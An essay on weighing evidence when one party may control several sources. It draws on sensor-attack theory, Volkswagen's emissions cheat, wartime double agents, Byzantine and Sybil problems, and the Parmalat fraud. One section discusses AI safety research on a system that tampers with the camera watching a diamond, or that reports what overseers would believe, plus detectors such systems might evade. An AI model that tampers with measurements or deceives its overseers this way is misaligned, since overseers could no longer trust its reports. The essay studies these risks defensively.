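The two pipes fail this condition even for one false sensor. A change in the first flow alters only two readings, its own and the total, and the condition requires more than two. The control centre can therefore detect one false reading but not correct it. A second meter on each pipe would solve the problem, because any change in the flows would then alter at least three of the five readings. For example, if only one reading is false and the meters show 4 and 6 on the first pipe, 3 and 3 on the second, and 9 for the total, the false reading must be the 4.

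The best method is to look for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This can take too long to be practical for large systems, so Fawzi and colleagues also propose a faster method, which is guaranteed to work in fewer cases.

These guarantees all depend on a limit to how many sensors the attacker controls, and no one can confirm from the readings alone that he is within it. The model also covers attacks on the connection between a sensor and the receiver, so a fabricator who controls the plant's AI system effectively controls all the sensors. Adding more gauges would not help the officer unless some of their readings reached her without passing through that system.

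Another approach is to send known signals through the channel. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) applies this to emission control, where the readings are zeros and ones and an attacker flips some of them. The receiver has known values placed at fixed points in the stream and counts how many arrive changed. If 100 out of 1,000 do, about a tenth of the real readings have probably changed too, and the receiver can correct for this. The estimate is reliable only if the attacker treats the known values like all the others, since an attacker who recognises them can leave them alone and alter the rest.

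### Volkswagen's emissions software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when an emissions test was under way and ran the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US rules allowed. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

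Volkswagen manipulated the quantity being measured, which is one of the five points at which someone can falsify a reading. The laboratory's instruments correctly recorded what came out of the exhaust pipe, so a residual test would have found no mismatch. The regulators wrongly assumed that a car behaves the same way on the road as in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment on board.

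### Designing a test for someone who may cheat

Regulators could accept that some people will cheat and design a test that still gives useful results, rather than try to make every test undetectable. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) work out the best way to do this in *Test Design under Falsification*, with emissions tests as one example.

In the model, an agent wants approval and can secretly make his case look better than it is. The further he moves the result from the truth, the greater the burden on him, such as technical difficulty or the risk of a fine. He knows how the test works before he decides whether to cheat. The test's designer wants to approve the cases that meet the standard and reject the others.

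Suppose an inspector measures the thickness of vessel walls, which is spread evenly between 10 and 30 millimetres. A wall is sound if it is at least 20 millimetres thick. Approval is worth £100,000 to the plant manager, and it costs him £20,000 to make a wall appear one millimetre thicker.

If the inspector passes every wall that appears to be 20 millimetres thick, a manager with a 16-millimetre wall can spend £80,000 on cheating and still be £20,000 better off. Every wall thicker than 15 millimetres will pass.

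Now suppose the inspector requires 25 millimetres. A manager whose wall is thinner than 20 millimetres would have to spend more than £100,000 to reach this standard, so he does not try. A manager with a 22-millimetre wall needs to spend only £60,000, so he does, and his vessel passes. The inspector therefore passes all the sound vessels and no others.

The stricter standard therefore deters only the managers of unsound vessels. Managers whose vessels are sound but below 25 millimetres still cheat, and the test depends on this because it would otherwise reject those vessels. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification and show that the best test always involves some of it.

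If cheating is cheaper, a stricter standard is not enough. Suppose each millimetre costs only £8,000. The strictest possible standard is 30 millimetres, but a manager whose wall is just under 20 can reach it for about £80,000, which leaves him a profit of £20,000. The best test then gives some unsound vessels a chance of approval if their managers do not cheat:

| True thickness | Cost of appearing to have 30 mm | Profit from cheating | Chance of approval without cheating |
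|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 20 mm | £80,000 | £20,000 | 20% |
| 19 mm | £88,000 | £12,000 | 12% |
| 18 mm | £96,000 | £4,000 | 4% |
| 17 mm | £104,000 | None | 0% |

A 12% chance of something worth £100,000 is worth £12,000 on average, so the manager with the 19-millimetre wall gains nothing by cheating. A slightly higher chance would make honesty the better choice. The inspector ends up approving about 12% of such vessels. If he rejected them all, their managers would all cheat and he would approve every one.

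If cheating is even easier, the best test may have to reject some sound vessels too. When nothing deters cheating, no test of this kind can provide information, because every manager will produce whatever result is most likely to be approved.

The safety officer would find parts of this scheme hard to use. The inspector would have to report only a pass or a fail, because the safety officer would not run the plant if she knew the wall was 19 millimetres thick. The inspector would also need to know how much cheating costs. Even a small chance of approving an unsound vessel may be too high when a failure could release toxic gas.

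The model also assumes that a bigger lie is harder to tell, which is often untrue of software and records. Someone who edits a pressure log can type one number as easily as another, so a stricter limit on pressure would not deter him. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that the decision-maker benefits from seeing how much falsification has taken place, because she can then give less weight to results that depend more on it. This helps most when falsification is easy, and if falsification takes no effort, she can learn nothing from the test unless she can see how much has taken place.

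### The diamond in the vault

Volkswagen knew what regulators measured and designed its software to satisfy those measurements. An AI system could end up doing the same because of how its developers select its actions, even if nobody intends it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People watch the diamond through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge which forecasts look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such forecasts.

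People judge whether the diamond is safe only by the camera's images, so if it disappears but the camera still shows it in place, they will be just as satisfied as if it were safe. They cannot rule this out by studying the system's plans, because many possible sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. A comment in *ARC's first technical report*, an online discussion of the problem, suggests that the system might even come to prefer such outcomes, because controlling what the camera shows can be easier than controlling everything else.

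Christiano and colleagues think that adding independent sensors, such as more cameras, is worthwhile, but they do not want to rely on them. They want a method that works even in the worst case, and more cameras might fail against a sufficiently capable system. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. The result on false sensors supports their caution, because nobody could be sure that a system operating all the machinery in the building would affect fewer than half of the cameras.

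The developers would prefer to ask the system what has happened. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent that the images are false. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. The developers could add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They could train it on simple cases where people are certain of the answer.

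This training could produce either of two reporters, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator and the human simulator. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe after seeing the images. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and the training answers don't favour either one. If the diamond is gone but the images look normal, the direct translator will answer that it is gone and the human simulator will answer that it is safe. Mistakes people make in the training cases would make the problem worse, because the human simulator would reproduce them and so match the training answers better than the direct translator would.

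The safety officer would face the same difficulty if she asked the plant's AI system whether the pressure log was accurate. Engineers could test its answers by opening the vessel to look for damage. But if the engineers could have reached the right conclusion from the log, correct answers would not show whether the system was reporting the vessel's condition or predicting what an engineer would think.

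In the online discussion, Cotra explains that people need to be able to understand that the diamond is gone from the room, but not how a thief took it. This makes the problem narrower than it may seem.

### Proposed answers

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards solving the problem or understanding why it is hard. Since then, researchers have mostly tested methods on easier versions of it.

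*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of text examples in which several measurements could all indicate success even though the desired outcome had not occurred. The paper's detection methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the sets, but worse than a model trained on the correct answers. The researchers built the false measurements into the examples, so the results do not show how the methods would perform against a system that was adapting to them.

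The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a way to detect tampering without relying on honest answers. Researchers would first use cases without camera tampering to find the normal reason why the predicted images show a diamond. They would then test whether the same reason explains the images in a new case. This would avoid the choice between the two reporters, but researchers would need a reliable way to find such explanations inside a large model and enough cases that they knew to be free of tampering.

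Some evidence now supports the assumption that models hold knowledge they do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that signals inside a model can predict whether a statement it has produced is true. It proposes using this knowledge by training a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and telling it each time which level applies. When people later use the model, they would ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking its work. But no such evaluator is available during training, so the model has to extrapolate from weaker ones. It might instead learn to satisfy a very careful human observer, who could still be wrong about the diamond.

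*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) examines a model's internal activity to find the answer the model represents internally as correct, even when it gives a different one. Adding the detected signal back into the model changed its answers, which suggests that the model uses this information. However, the method cannot distinguish information that training has erased from information the model never had, and it fails on models trained to evade it.

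That last limitation matters most for the vault. If developers used the readout to choose the system's actions, their search would favour any actions that produced both good images and a reassuring readout, and the readout could become one more measurement for the system to satisfy. At the plant, the officer would also have to make sure that the readout reached her unaltered.

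## What agreement between sources proves when one party may control them

A safety officer who doubts the pressure log can compare it with the inspection certificate and the staff reports. Agreement among all three is strong evidence that the log is accurate if any errors in them would be independent, but much weaker evidence if one party may have decided what all three report.

*Corroboration* is support for a claim from a second source whose errors have different causes from the first source's. *Common control* means that one party determines what several apparently separate channels report. The two can look identical on the officer's screen.

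### Why agreement is usually strong evidence

Suppose an unreliable alarm went off during the night, and the officer is now only 50% sure that the pressure stayed within the safe limit. She asks the operators who were on duty. When the pressure has stayed within the limit, an honest operator says so 90% of the time. When it has not, he mistakenly says it has 10% of the time. One reassuring answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

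If the operators make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply. Two reassuring answers have a combined ratio of 9 × 9 = 81, three have 729, and n have 9ⁿ. Three answers would raise her confidence from 50% to 99.9%.

### A small chance of common control

Now suppose the answers reach her as typed messages through the plant's AI system. She allows a 1% chance that someone controls the system and would make every answer reassuring, whatever the pressure did. If q is that chance, p is the probability that an honest operator reassures her when the claim is true, and f is the probability that he does so when it is false, the ratio for n reassuring answers is:

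[q + (1 − q)pⁿ] ÷ [q + (1 − q)fⁿ]

For three answers this is 0.7317 ÷ 0.01099, or about 67. The table compares several values of q:

| Agreeing answers | Known to be independent | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 81 | 74 | 41 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 729 | 365 | 67 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 585 | 59 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 349 | 36 | 4.1 |

A 1% chance of common control hardly affects the first answer, but it removes about nine-tenths of the value of three.

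As with a single document that may be forged, the ratio can never exceed 1 ÷ q, because the denominator never falls below q. If the chance of common control is 1%, the ratio cannot exceed 100, no matter how many operators there are or how observant they are.

The ratio falls after the first few answers because honest people make mistakes. Even if the pressure was normal all night, ten honest operators would all say so only 35% of the time, and fifty only about once in 200 times. A fabricator can produce fifty matching answers every time. The officer's suspicion of common control should therefore grow from 1% to about 3% after three reassuring answers, 5% after ten, 14% after twenty and 80% after fifty. By then the ratio is only 1.5, and her belief that the pressure was normal is back down to 60%.

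A single dissenting answer would matter a great deal if the decision-maker were certain that a fabricator would make every source agree. Nine reassuring answers and one worrying one would then rule out a fabricator, and their likelihood ratio would be 9⁸, or about 43 million. But a fabricator who understood this would include a dissenter. If he did so half the time, the ratio would drop to about 78.

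### Too many witnesses

Unanimity can be suspicious even when nobody is cheating. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates the effect of a shared fault that occasionally affects every source. One of its examples is a police line-up in which witnesses try to identify the culprit from six people.

They took their error rates from an experiment with a staged crime. Witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time when he was present, and the researchers estimated that an innocent suspect would be picked about 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because the other five people look nothing like the description. They also assumed that 90% of witnesses at a biased line-up choose the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

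If the suspect is initially 50% likely to be guilty, the probability of guilt peaks below 95% after three unanimous identifications and falls to about 52% after thirteen. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues find a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court with 23 judges for most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to convict. The calculation supports this rule, but the Talmud gives a different reason, that a sentence must wait until the next day in case someone finds a new point for the defence. The model also treats the judges' votes as independent, though the researchers acknowledge that judges who discuss a case will influence one another.

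Another of their examples is a computer that checks whether a number is prime. Each run of a standard test catches at least three-quarters of the numbers that are not prime, so 64 runs should let one through with probability at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But all the runs use the same machine, and the researchers estimate a chance of roughly 1 in 4 trillion that a stray memory error within a month will make the program accept every number. That chance is about 2⁸⁰ times larger than the intended error rate, and more runs cannot reduce it. The plant's AI system limits what the officer can learn from many operators in the same way.

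Fabrication differs from accidental bias in two ways. First, a badly run line-up may still contain some information, because a few witnesses may recognise the real culprit, and with enough witnesses this would eventually show. Answers that one person has made up contain no such information. Second, the police are as likely to run a biased line-up for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, whereas a fabricator may act only when the truth is against him. This makes little difference with a few sources. But if there is a 1% chance that he would step in whenever the pressure had been too high, 44 or more unanimous answers have a likelihood ratio below 1, so they count against the claim they all make.

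### Lewis and BonJour on agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have studied agreement because some of them, coherentists, think beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Erik Olsson reviews the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Much of it goes back to C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 considered rather unreliable witnesses independently telling the same story. Each report is weak evidence, but together they can make the story highly probable, because people inventing stories would be unlikely to invent the same one.

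The more specific the story, the stronger this argument is. If two operators who heard nothing each name one of the plant's twenty valves at random, they will match only one time in twenty. If the manager has told both of them what to say, they will match every time, however much detail he adds.

Lewis thought that agreement between witnesses counts as evidence only if each has at least a little initial credibility. In 1985 Laurence BonJour replied that independent witnesses can establish a fact by agreeing even if none of them has any individual credibility. Michael Huemer and later Olsson proved him wrong on the usual definitions. A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the ratios of independent reports multiply, so the combined ratio of any number of worthless reports is still 1. If each report has a ratio even slightly above 1, agreement strengthens the case. Ten independent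 reports, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 1,024.

Huemer has since changed his mind and now thinks the proof defines both independence and lack of credibility badly. He has proposed other definitions under which BonJour's position is at least consistent. This dispute matters less to the officer than the assumption Lewis and BonJour share, that the witnesses are independent. Neither gives a reason to trust agreement among witnesses who may all be following the manager's instructions.

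### Two instruments or one

A second result from the same instrument is sometimes stronger evidence than one from a different instrument, although scientists usually think the reverse. Bovens and Hartmann show this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, using a model in which an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random answers, and nobody knows which. Matching answers from one instrument make it less likely that the instrument is random, which sometimes strengthens the evidence more than an answer from a second instrument would.

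Suppose the officer thinks a gauge has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one shows normal pressure at random 10% of the time. One normal reading is then 3.5 times as likely if the pressure is normal as if it isn't. For two normal readings, that ratio rises to about 12 if they come from different gauges of the same kind, but to 26 if they come from the same gauge.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources are seldom random. If a researcher runs the same calculation on the same data twice, a mistaken method will give the same wrong answer both times. He therefore replaces the random instruments with biased ones, which always give the same answer. For the officer's gauges, if 10% of the unreliable ones are stuck on "normal", the ratios become:

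| How unreliable gauges behave | Two normal readings from one gauge | A normal reading from each of two gauges |
|---|---|---|
| They give random answers | 26 | 12 |
| They always give the same answer | 3.5 | 12 |

When gauges can stick, a second reading from the same gauge adds no evidence. The stuck-gauge version is closer to forgery, and Claveau's examples of bias include researchers who falsify results to suit a sponsor. This version also describes common control. If one person sets both gauges, they are either both reliable or both stuck on "normal", so the figure of 12 falls to 3.5 here too.

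Even in this model, making sources more independent can weaken the evidence. Claveau found such cases among sources that share some but not all of their faults, but only when each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both models for assuming that an unreliable instrument supplies no relevant information. That is a serious simplification for scientific instruments, many of which are merely inaccurate, but it fits a channel that a fabricator fully controls.

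### When everything fits together

The officer's three channels, the certificate, the summary and the log, cover different matters, and she may be reassured that they fit together. Olsson doubts that such coherence is a reliable sign of truth.

Philosophers have proposed ways to measure coherence. One measure divides the probability that all the claims in a set are true by the probability that at least one is. Two identical claims then score 1, and two claims that cannot both be true score 0. They hoped that a more coherent set of reports would always be more likely to be true, provided that the witnesses were independent, each had some credibility, and everything else was equal.

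Bovens and Hartmann showed in 2003 that no measure of agreement based only on what the reports claim can always rank sets of claims by how likely they are to be true. Olsson published a different proof in 2005. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses two sets of three claims. The first set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are not very reliable, but the second is more likely to be true if they are more reliable. A measure that ignores the witnesses must rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

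Coherence still has some use despite these proofs. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, on almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually the more probable one. Other critics think the proofs hold too little constant when they compare sets. Olsson himself accepts that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs. But all of this concerns independent witnesses. A fabricator who controls three channels can make them as coherent as he likes whatever the state of the vessel, so their coherence is evidence only of his skill.

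The manager can also improve a story by adding to it. In an example from this debate, one person says that Tweety is a bird and another says that Tweety cannot fly. These statements fit together badly until a third person says that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that such additions make a set of statements more coherent but less likely to be entirely true, because each adds another claim that could be false. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that the third person's statement is also new evidence, which can make the larger set more probable than the smaller one. Their reply works only if that statement has some value as evidence. A maintenance note that explains an odd dip in the pressure log has none if the manager would have written it whether or not it was true.

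### How many dishonest participants a group can tolerate

Computer scientists face a related problem when a system depends on several machines and some may be faulty or hostile. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes it using an army. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger, but some of the generals are traitors, perhaps including the commander. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

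Three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant claims the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which.

Four generals, a commander and three lieutenants, can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received and then follows the majority. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they share the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors, so more than two-thirds must be loyal. A single receiver comparing sensors needs only a majority of good ones,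 but the generals need more because a traitor can tell different people different things.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove this limit. If the commander signs one order to attack and another to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the signed orders and know he is the traitor. With such signatures, loyal generals can agree no matter how many traitors there are.

This result concerns whether the generals agree, not whether what they agree on is true. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their methods ensure only that every machine uses the same value. They recommend several separate input devices for anything important, such as more than one radar in a missile defence system. At the plant, a signature would stop the manager from forging the inspector's certificate, but it would not help if the inspector had honestly signed a certificate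 based on a gauge that the manager had adjusted.

The proofs also assume that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that she can tell if one is missing. None of these assumptions is safe when every message passes through a system the fabricator may control. Signatures would reveal altered messages and false senders, but the system could still withhold a signed refusal.

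### One party posing as many

A rule that more than two-thirds of participants must be honest is useful only if someone can count them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows how difficult that can be on a network where strangers know each other only through messages. In a *Sybil attack*, one party pretends to be many. If there are 100 honest participants, one attacker posing as 50 more is enough to break the rule.

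Two strangers can prove directly that they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For instance, each might have to solve a difficult puzzle within the same minute. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten people. If the participants take the test at different times, he can reuse the same computer to pass as any number of people.

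Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If a newcomer needs three people to vouch for him, an attacker who has three identities in the group can use them to admit as many more as he wants.

Douceur concludes that large networks need a trusted authority to ensure that each participant has only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* adds that, in practice, someone has to check this manually or in person, which can be expensive, and that the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

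The officer can check who her sources are more easily than a stranger on a network can. If she messages ten operators, the AI system could write all ten replies, but she knows the operators and can go and find them. Douceur's model deliberately excludes this kind of direct physical contact. However, meeting the operators proves only that they are ten different people. If the manager has threatened to dismiss anyone who mentions the valve, all ten will give her the manager's answer.

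### What makes a second source useful

In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that they had measured neutrinos, a type of subatomic particle, apparently travelling faster than light. Claveau notes that repeating the experiment with the same equipment would have convinced few people, because any hidden fault would have produced the same result again. Another group, ICARUS, could test the claim with its own detector. Both experiments used neutrinos from the same beam at CERN, the European physics laboratory, so they were not completely independent. But the official explanation was a defect in OPERA's detector that ICARUS's detector did not share.

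The officer likewise needs a source that avoids whatever might have corrupted the others. Suppose three operators have reassured her through the AI system, with a ratio of 67 after she allows for a 1% chance of common control. She now consults a fourth source, which is as accurate as an honest operator and also reassures her. The value of this answer depends on whether a fabricator who controlled the first three could have controlled the fourth:

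| Chance that he could also control the fourth source | Ratio for all four answers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 65 |
| 50% | 118 |
| 10% | 330 |
| 0% | 599 |

A fourth message through the same system slightly weakens her case, while an answer from an equally fallible source outside his control makes it nine times stronger. Even if there were a 10% chance that he had compromised the new source, its answer would make her case about five times stronger.

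A fabricator is less likely to have reached a source if he could not predict that the decision-maker would use it. If she always asks the shift leader, a plant manager who wants to deceive her has to win over only one person. If he has won over five of the plant's twenty operators and she picks three at random, the chance that all three are on his side is less than 1%. She also has to speak to them in person, because if she sends her questions through the plant's AI system, the manager can answer them whichever operators she picks.

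## Cases in which one adversary controlled several sources

For much of the Second World War, German military intelligence, the Abwehr, believed it had a network of spies in Britain whose reports it could compare with one another. British officers wrote or approved nearly all of those reports. A British sabotage organisation, the auditors of an Italian dairy company and the owner of a small software project have also had to judge several sources that one adversary secretly controlled.

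### The Double-Cross System

When the British Security Service, MI5, caught a German spy, it often persuaded him to go on reporting to Germany under its direction. Andrew's *MI5 in World War II* puts the number of agents MI5 turned at 120. From January 1941 a committee under the Oxford historian J. C. Masterman coordinated the false information they sent. Masterman's *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972), which he wrote as a report for MI5 in 1945, claims that Britain "actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country".

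Controlling some agents helped MI5 gain control of others. Norman Holmes Pearson, who worked with British intelligence during the war, explains in the report's foreword that intercepted radio messages revealed the existence of new spies. If the Abwehr doubted one agent and sent a second to check on him, MI5 would probably catch the second man too and could have him confirm the first man's story. The British found and neutralised all but four of the Abwehr's agents, according to Sharma's undergraduate thesis *A Game of Human Chess* (2015), which relies on the historian Terry Crowdy for this claim.

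The Abwehr would have stopped listening to agents who were always wrong, so MI5 also had them send "chicken feed", true information of little value. In 1942 one agent posted a letter warning of the Allied landings in North Africa. MI5 made sure it arrived too late for the Germans to use, but it still raised the agent's standing with them.

A record of accurate reports is weaker evidence of a spy's loyalty than it seems. A controlled spy also sends accurate reports when they do his controllers no harm, so harmless truths are almost as likely to come from him as from a genuine spy. The Abwehr could have learned much more about whether an agent was genuine from facts Britain would never have given away, such as the date of a landing, sent early enough for Germany to resist it.

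MI5 could also find out which lies had worked. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German messages, including officers' discussions of the agents' reports. Pearson calls this the test of any deception plan. If the Germans doubted a story, MI5 could change it without the Germans knowing they had helped.

Juan Pujol García, a Catalan businessman whom MI5 called Garbo, posted the letter. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 28 sub-agents, most of them supposedly in Britain but some as far away as Ceylon, and convinced the Germans that they were real and productive. Because all the sub-agents' reports came through Pujol, even a 1% chance that the British controlled him would have limited the reports' combined likelihood ratio to 100.

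One of Pujol's imaginary sub-agents lived in Liverpool, where he would almost certainly have seen the ships gathering for the North African landings. MI5 had him fall ill and die, then placed a death notice in a local newspaper. Any German who looked it up would have found apparent confirmation of the death from a source with no connection to Pujol.

The network's most important task was to persuade the Germans that the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944 were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Just after midnight on 9 June, Pujol's station made this claim in a message lasting two hours and two minutes. The message cited an unwitting source in the Cabinet Office who had mentioned 75 divisions in England, according to a passage by Nigel West quoted in Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*. Four weeks after the landings, according to Andrew, MI5 told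 Churchill that the Germans had stopped or recalled divisions they meant to send from Calais to Normandy. Berlin awarded Pujol the Iron Cross.

### How much was German negligence?

The length of Pujol's message was a warning sign. British agents in occupied Europe kept their transmissions below five minutes so that direction-finding vans could not locate them. Several of the historians Coldspur quotes are astonished that the Germans never asked how Pujol could stay on the air for two hours. David Kahn thinks the risk instead convinced the Germans that the message must be important.

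Coldspur also points out that Britain's radio detection service had relaxed its search for transmitters at home and become rather slow. A real spy might therefore have survived a long transmission more often than the historians assume. But the Germans presumably did not know this, so they should still have been suspicious of the message.

Abwehr officers also had little to gain from questioning their agents' reliability. An officer who exposed Pujol would have lost his best source. Michael Howard, the official historian of British deception, writes that officers in Lisbon, Madrid and other comfortable postings felt they were earning their keep as long as they supplied some kind of information. According to David Kenyon, Abwehr stations passed reports to Berlin without evaluating them, partly to justify their salaries and expenses.

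Kenyon adds that a report the Abwehr believed did not necessarily convince the high command or change German policy. MI5's account to Churchill shows that the Germans held divisions back because they feared an attack near Calais, but not how much of that fear came from Pujol. Masterman rejected the easy explanation that the British were very clever and the Germans very stupid. Sharma attributes much of the success to codebreaking and MI5's organisation of the system, along with German failures.

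To discover the truth, the Germans needed a source that the British could not shape, such as a spy MI5 had missed or thorough air reconnaissance. The British prepared for air reconnaissance with dummy tanks and other physical deception. Roger Hesketh, who planned much of the Normandy deception, thought that such schemes succeed because the enemy can seldom see for himself what is happening on the other side.

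German codebreakers could read some British codes, which gave them a way to check whether their own Enigma cipher was secure. Christian Jennings explains that they found no mention in those British messages of anything sent in Enigma. They wrongly concluded that Enigma was secure. The lack of any mention would have been good evidence only if the British had been likely to discuss Enigma material in codes the Germans could read.

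The Abwehr had also given some agents a way to signal that they had been caught. Eddie Chapman, whom MI5 called Zigzag, was supposed to begin each message with five Fs and leave them out if someone was forcing him to transmit. Sharma reproduces Chapman's code from MI5's record of his interrogation. Once Chapman had explained the signal, his MI5 controllers could add the five Fs themselves.

### The Dutch resistance radios

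Germany was running a similar operation against Britain. The Special Operations Executive (SOE) trained agents in Britain and sent them to organise sabotage in occupied Europe. In March 1942 the Germans arrested Hubert Lauwers, an SOE radio operator in the Netherlands. Hermann Giskes, an Abwehr officer, persuaded him to keep transmitting to London.

Lauwers agreed to transmit for the Germans because he expected London to notice that he had been captured. His security check was a deliberate mistake at the sixteenth letter of a message. He gave the Germans a false version of the check and left the real one out of his messages. SOE staff in London saw that the check was missing but carried on as if he were free.

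The Germans then used his radio to arrange the arrival of other agents. They met each one as he landed and took his radio and codes, and Giskes eventually ran more than a dozen radio links. London could compare reports from what seemed to be several groups, but it had set up the later links through the ones Giskes already held. The Germans captured more than fifty agents and killed most of them.

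SOE staff had a reason to discount the missing checks. Poor reception garbled many messages, and free agents sometimes forgot or skipped their checks. Suppose a free agent leaves out his check in 20% of messages and a captured one in 90%. One omission then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of capture, so staff who had put the chance of capture at 10% should have raised it to 33%.

Further omissions add little evidence of capture, because an agent who has forgotten his check will leave it out every time. If 20% of free agents and 90% of captured agents never use their checks, the chance that the agent has been captured stays at 33% however many messages arrive. If each omission were independent, a second would raise the chance to 69% and a third to 91%. London would have needed a different test, such as a question that only a free agent would answer in a certain way.

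Even a 33% chance that the Germans controlled the network should have been enough to stop the flights. SOE could tolerate some doubt about whether a report on German troops was accurate, but not about whether Germans would be waiting for the next agent. Its staff seem to have asked whether the network was probably genuine, when they should have asked whether the risk to the next agent was low enough.

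Leo Marks, who took charge of SOE's codes, later described another warning sign. Agents working in danger often made coding mistakes that left their messages unreadable, but the messages from the Netherlands contained almost none. This made him suspect that someone was giving the operators time and supervision.

Someone reporting in person could have revealed the truth. London repeatedly asked for a representative of the resistance to return, but the Germans always had an excuse. In August 1943 two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped and made their way to Switzerland, where they reported what had happened. The Germans used the captured radios to warn London that the two men were now working for the Gestapo. When the pair reached Britain in early 1944, the British locked them up.

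Giskes ended the deception on 1 April 1944 with a mocking message to SOE. Some people in the Netherlands suspected that the British had knowingly sacrificed the agents, or that a traitor in London had helped the Germans. A Dutch parliamentary commission investigated after the war and blamed serious mistakes instead.

### Forged confirmations from a bank

Auditors are supposed to avoid this kind of dependence by checking a company's accounts against records that somebody else keeps. To verify cash, they can ask the bank for a *confirmation*, a direct statement of what is in the account. The confirmation is valuable only if it comes from the bank.

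The Italian dairy company Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after a forged bank confirmation came to light. According to a complaint that the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed that December, Parmalat had overstated its assets by at least €3.95 billion. It claimed that its Cayman Islands subsidiary, Bonlat, held this money at Bank of America in New York. Bonlat's auditor relied on a forged letter with the bank's heading, which confirmed the balance of an account that did not exist.

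The auditor of Parmalat's subsidiary Bonlat checked the company's books against a letter that appeared to come from its bank, but people at Parmalat had produced both. Press reports at the time said the auditor's request to the bank had gone out through Parmalat's own mail service, which would have given people there the chance to intercept it. Another firm audited the whole group and relied on the work of Bonlat's auditor, so both firms depended on the same letter.

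Parmalat also kept borrowing, which was odd for a company with so much cash. The SEC alleged that it had falsely told investors it was using spare cash to buy back €2.9 billion of its debt. A company can have good reasons to borrow while it holds cash, so the borrowing was weaker evidence than a reply from the bank would have been. When Bank of America finally received an enquiry, it said the confirmation was false, and Parmalat collapsed within days.

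Writing directly to a bank does not help if the fraudster supplies the address. Russell Wasendorf, who ran the American brokerage Peregrine Financial Group, forged bank statements for almost twenty years. He confessed in 2012 that he had opened a post office box in the bank's name. Auditors and regulators mailed their forms to this box, and he filled them in and sent them back. The fraud came to light as a regulator was switching to an online system that reached the bank itself.

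Auditing standards now deal with both weaknesses. ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, requires auditors to control the process by choosing whom to ask, checking that the request is properly addressed, sending it themselves and asking for a direct reply. If they doubt the reply, they must investigate further, for instance by telephoning the supposed sender.

The American standard AS 2310 applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It requires auditors to ask whoever holds a company's cash to confirm the amount, or to obtain equally direct evidence by personally consulting the holder's records. If another company relays the request and reply, auditors must also consider whether the audited company could interfere with that service.

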